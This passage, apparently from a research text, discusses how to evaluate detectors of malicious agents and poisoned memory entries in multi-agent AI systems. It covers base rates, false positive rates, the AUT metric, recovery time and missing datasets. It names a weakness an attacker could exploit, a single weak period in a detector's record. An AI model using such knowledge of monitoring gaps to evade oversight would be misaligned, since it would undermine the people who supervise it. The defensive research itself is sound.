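| 2% | 21% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 38% |

The same detector's alarms are correct 93% of the time when half of the test cases are attacks, but 21% of the time when one in 50 is. This is the reason for the third *TESSERACT* rule. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid mostly on malware, its F1 score fell from 0.96 on test data with 90% malware to 0.30 on test data with 10%.

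The right-hand column assumes that the detection rate stays the same, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks. If benign and malicious scores followed bell curves of equal width, cutting the false positive rate from 4.8% to 0.1% would reduce detection from 61.8% to about 13%. The detector would then find roughly one of the ten malicious agents. The self-trained detector by Piet and colleagues largely avoided this drop, but it was tested on single prompts that mostly reused familiar text. Testers should report detection at several false positive rates, including very low ones.

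Nobody knows what share of real agent activity is malicious, and the share probably differs between systems and changes over time. Even for Android apps, Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates ranging from 6% to 18.8%. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) recommend reassessing the share regularly. For agents, a table like the one above reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure.

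If attacks are as rare in the test as in deployment, each round contains too few to measure the detection rate precisely. With ten malicious checks in a round, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points. Testers can keep attacks rare in the stream the detector learns from, and measure detection by running a copy of the detector on a larger set of attacks after each round.

### What to report

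Averages can hide the rounds that matter most. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise a classifier's performance over time as the area under its curve. If $f_k$ is the score in period $k$ of $N$, this is

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}.$$

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 over five periods has an AUT of 0.75, the same as one that scores 0.75 every time. But an attacker needs only the weak third period to succeed. AUT is useful for comparing detectors, but testers should publish the score for each period beside it.

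Evaluators should also report *recovery time*, the number of rounds a detector takes to return to its earlier level after a change. They should define recovery in advance, for example as three rounds in a row within two percentage points of the earlier average. If the detector hasn't recovered when the next change arrives, they should record the result as "not recovered", because leaving such cases out would make the average recovery look faster than it was.

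Tests should count false alarms separately for honest agents that have just changed. Suppose a tenth of the honest agents receive a new tool, and the detector flags 30% of them but only 2% of the others. The overall false positive rate is only 4.8%, which hides the fact that the new tool is nearly unusable. The test also needs enough newly changed agents. If a detector flags none of 50, its true false positive rate for such agents could still be as high as about 6%.

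The burden of a defence includes the labels it uses, the alarms people must review, the computing time, the delay it adds to each task, the storage for old data or old detectors, and the honest work that the team fails to finish. *AutoDojo* found that several defences that stopped the fixed attack also substantially reduced the number of completed tasks.

One run of 100 rounds isn't 100 independent tests, because a bad update in round 40 can affect every later round. Testers need several complete runs with different random starting points and event orders. If two defences face the same sequence in each run, comparing them run by run is more informative than comparing their averages across runs.

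### The missing data

Simulated changes are only as accurate as the guesses behind them, so the best test would use records from multi-agent systems in real use. Long records exist of people talking to chatbots. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes several, including WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million conversations from five months of 2023. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. *ProAgentBench* (2026) contains 28,528 events from people's computer use, about a quarter of which involve a language model.

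These datasets could show how people's requests change over time, which is one cause of benign drift, but not how agents' messages to one another change. There seems to be no public record of timestamped messages between deployed agents, although companies that run multi-agent systems may well have their own. Piet and colleagues had a similar problem with chatbots, because privacy rules keep researchers from seeing providers' traffic.

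Datasets made for security research have the opposite weakness. The one behind *DriftNet* has 12,536 records of agents at work, with a label for each of 71,024 steps. But a single program generated all the records, and they are split into training and test data by task, not by date. A simple lookup table can also classify 86% of the records correctly using the names and contacts in them. Jain and colleagues have released 18,422 contests between attackers and defenders from an open competition, but each defender is a single model.

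A suitable dataset would record the sender and recipient of each message, every tool call, and everything agents wrote to or read from memory. It would also log new tools, model upgrades and other authorised changes, so that researchers could compare false alarms before and after each change.

The dates used to order test data need care. Chow and colleagues found that sorting apps by creation date misrepresents what an antivirus program faces, because old apps reappear. They recommend using the date an app reached the market. A poisoned memory entry has at least three relevant dates: when the attacker wrote it, when an agent first used it and when somebody discovered it. The detector had to recognise the attack on the second date and could have started to learn from the label on the third.

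Until such data exist, a research group could record its own team of agents doing ordinary work for several months. It could then rebuild the team as it was at different dates and attack the copies. The benign drift would be real, and the testers would know which activity was an attack, although they would still have to guess what attackers will try next.
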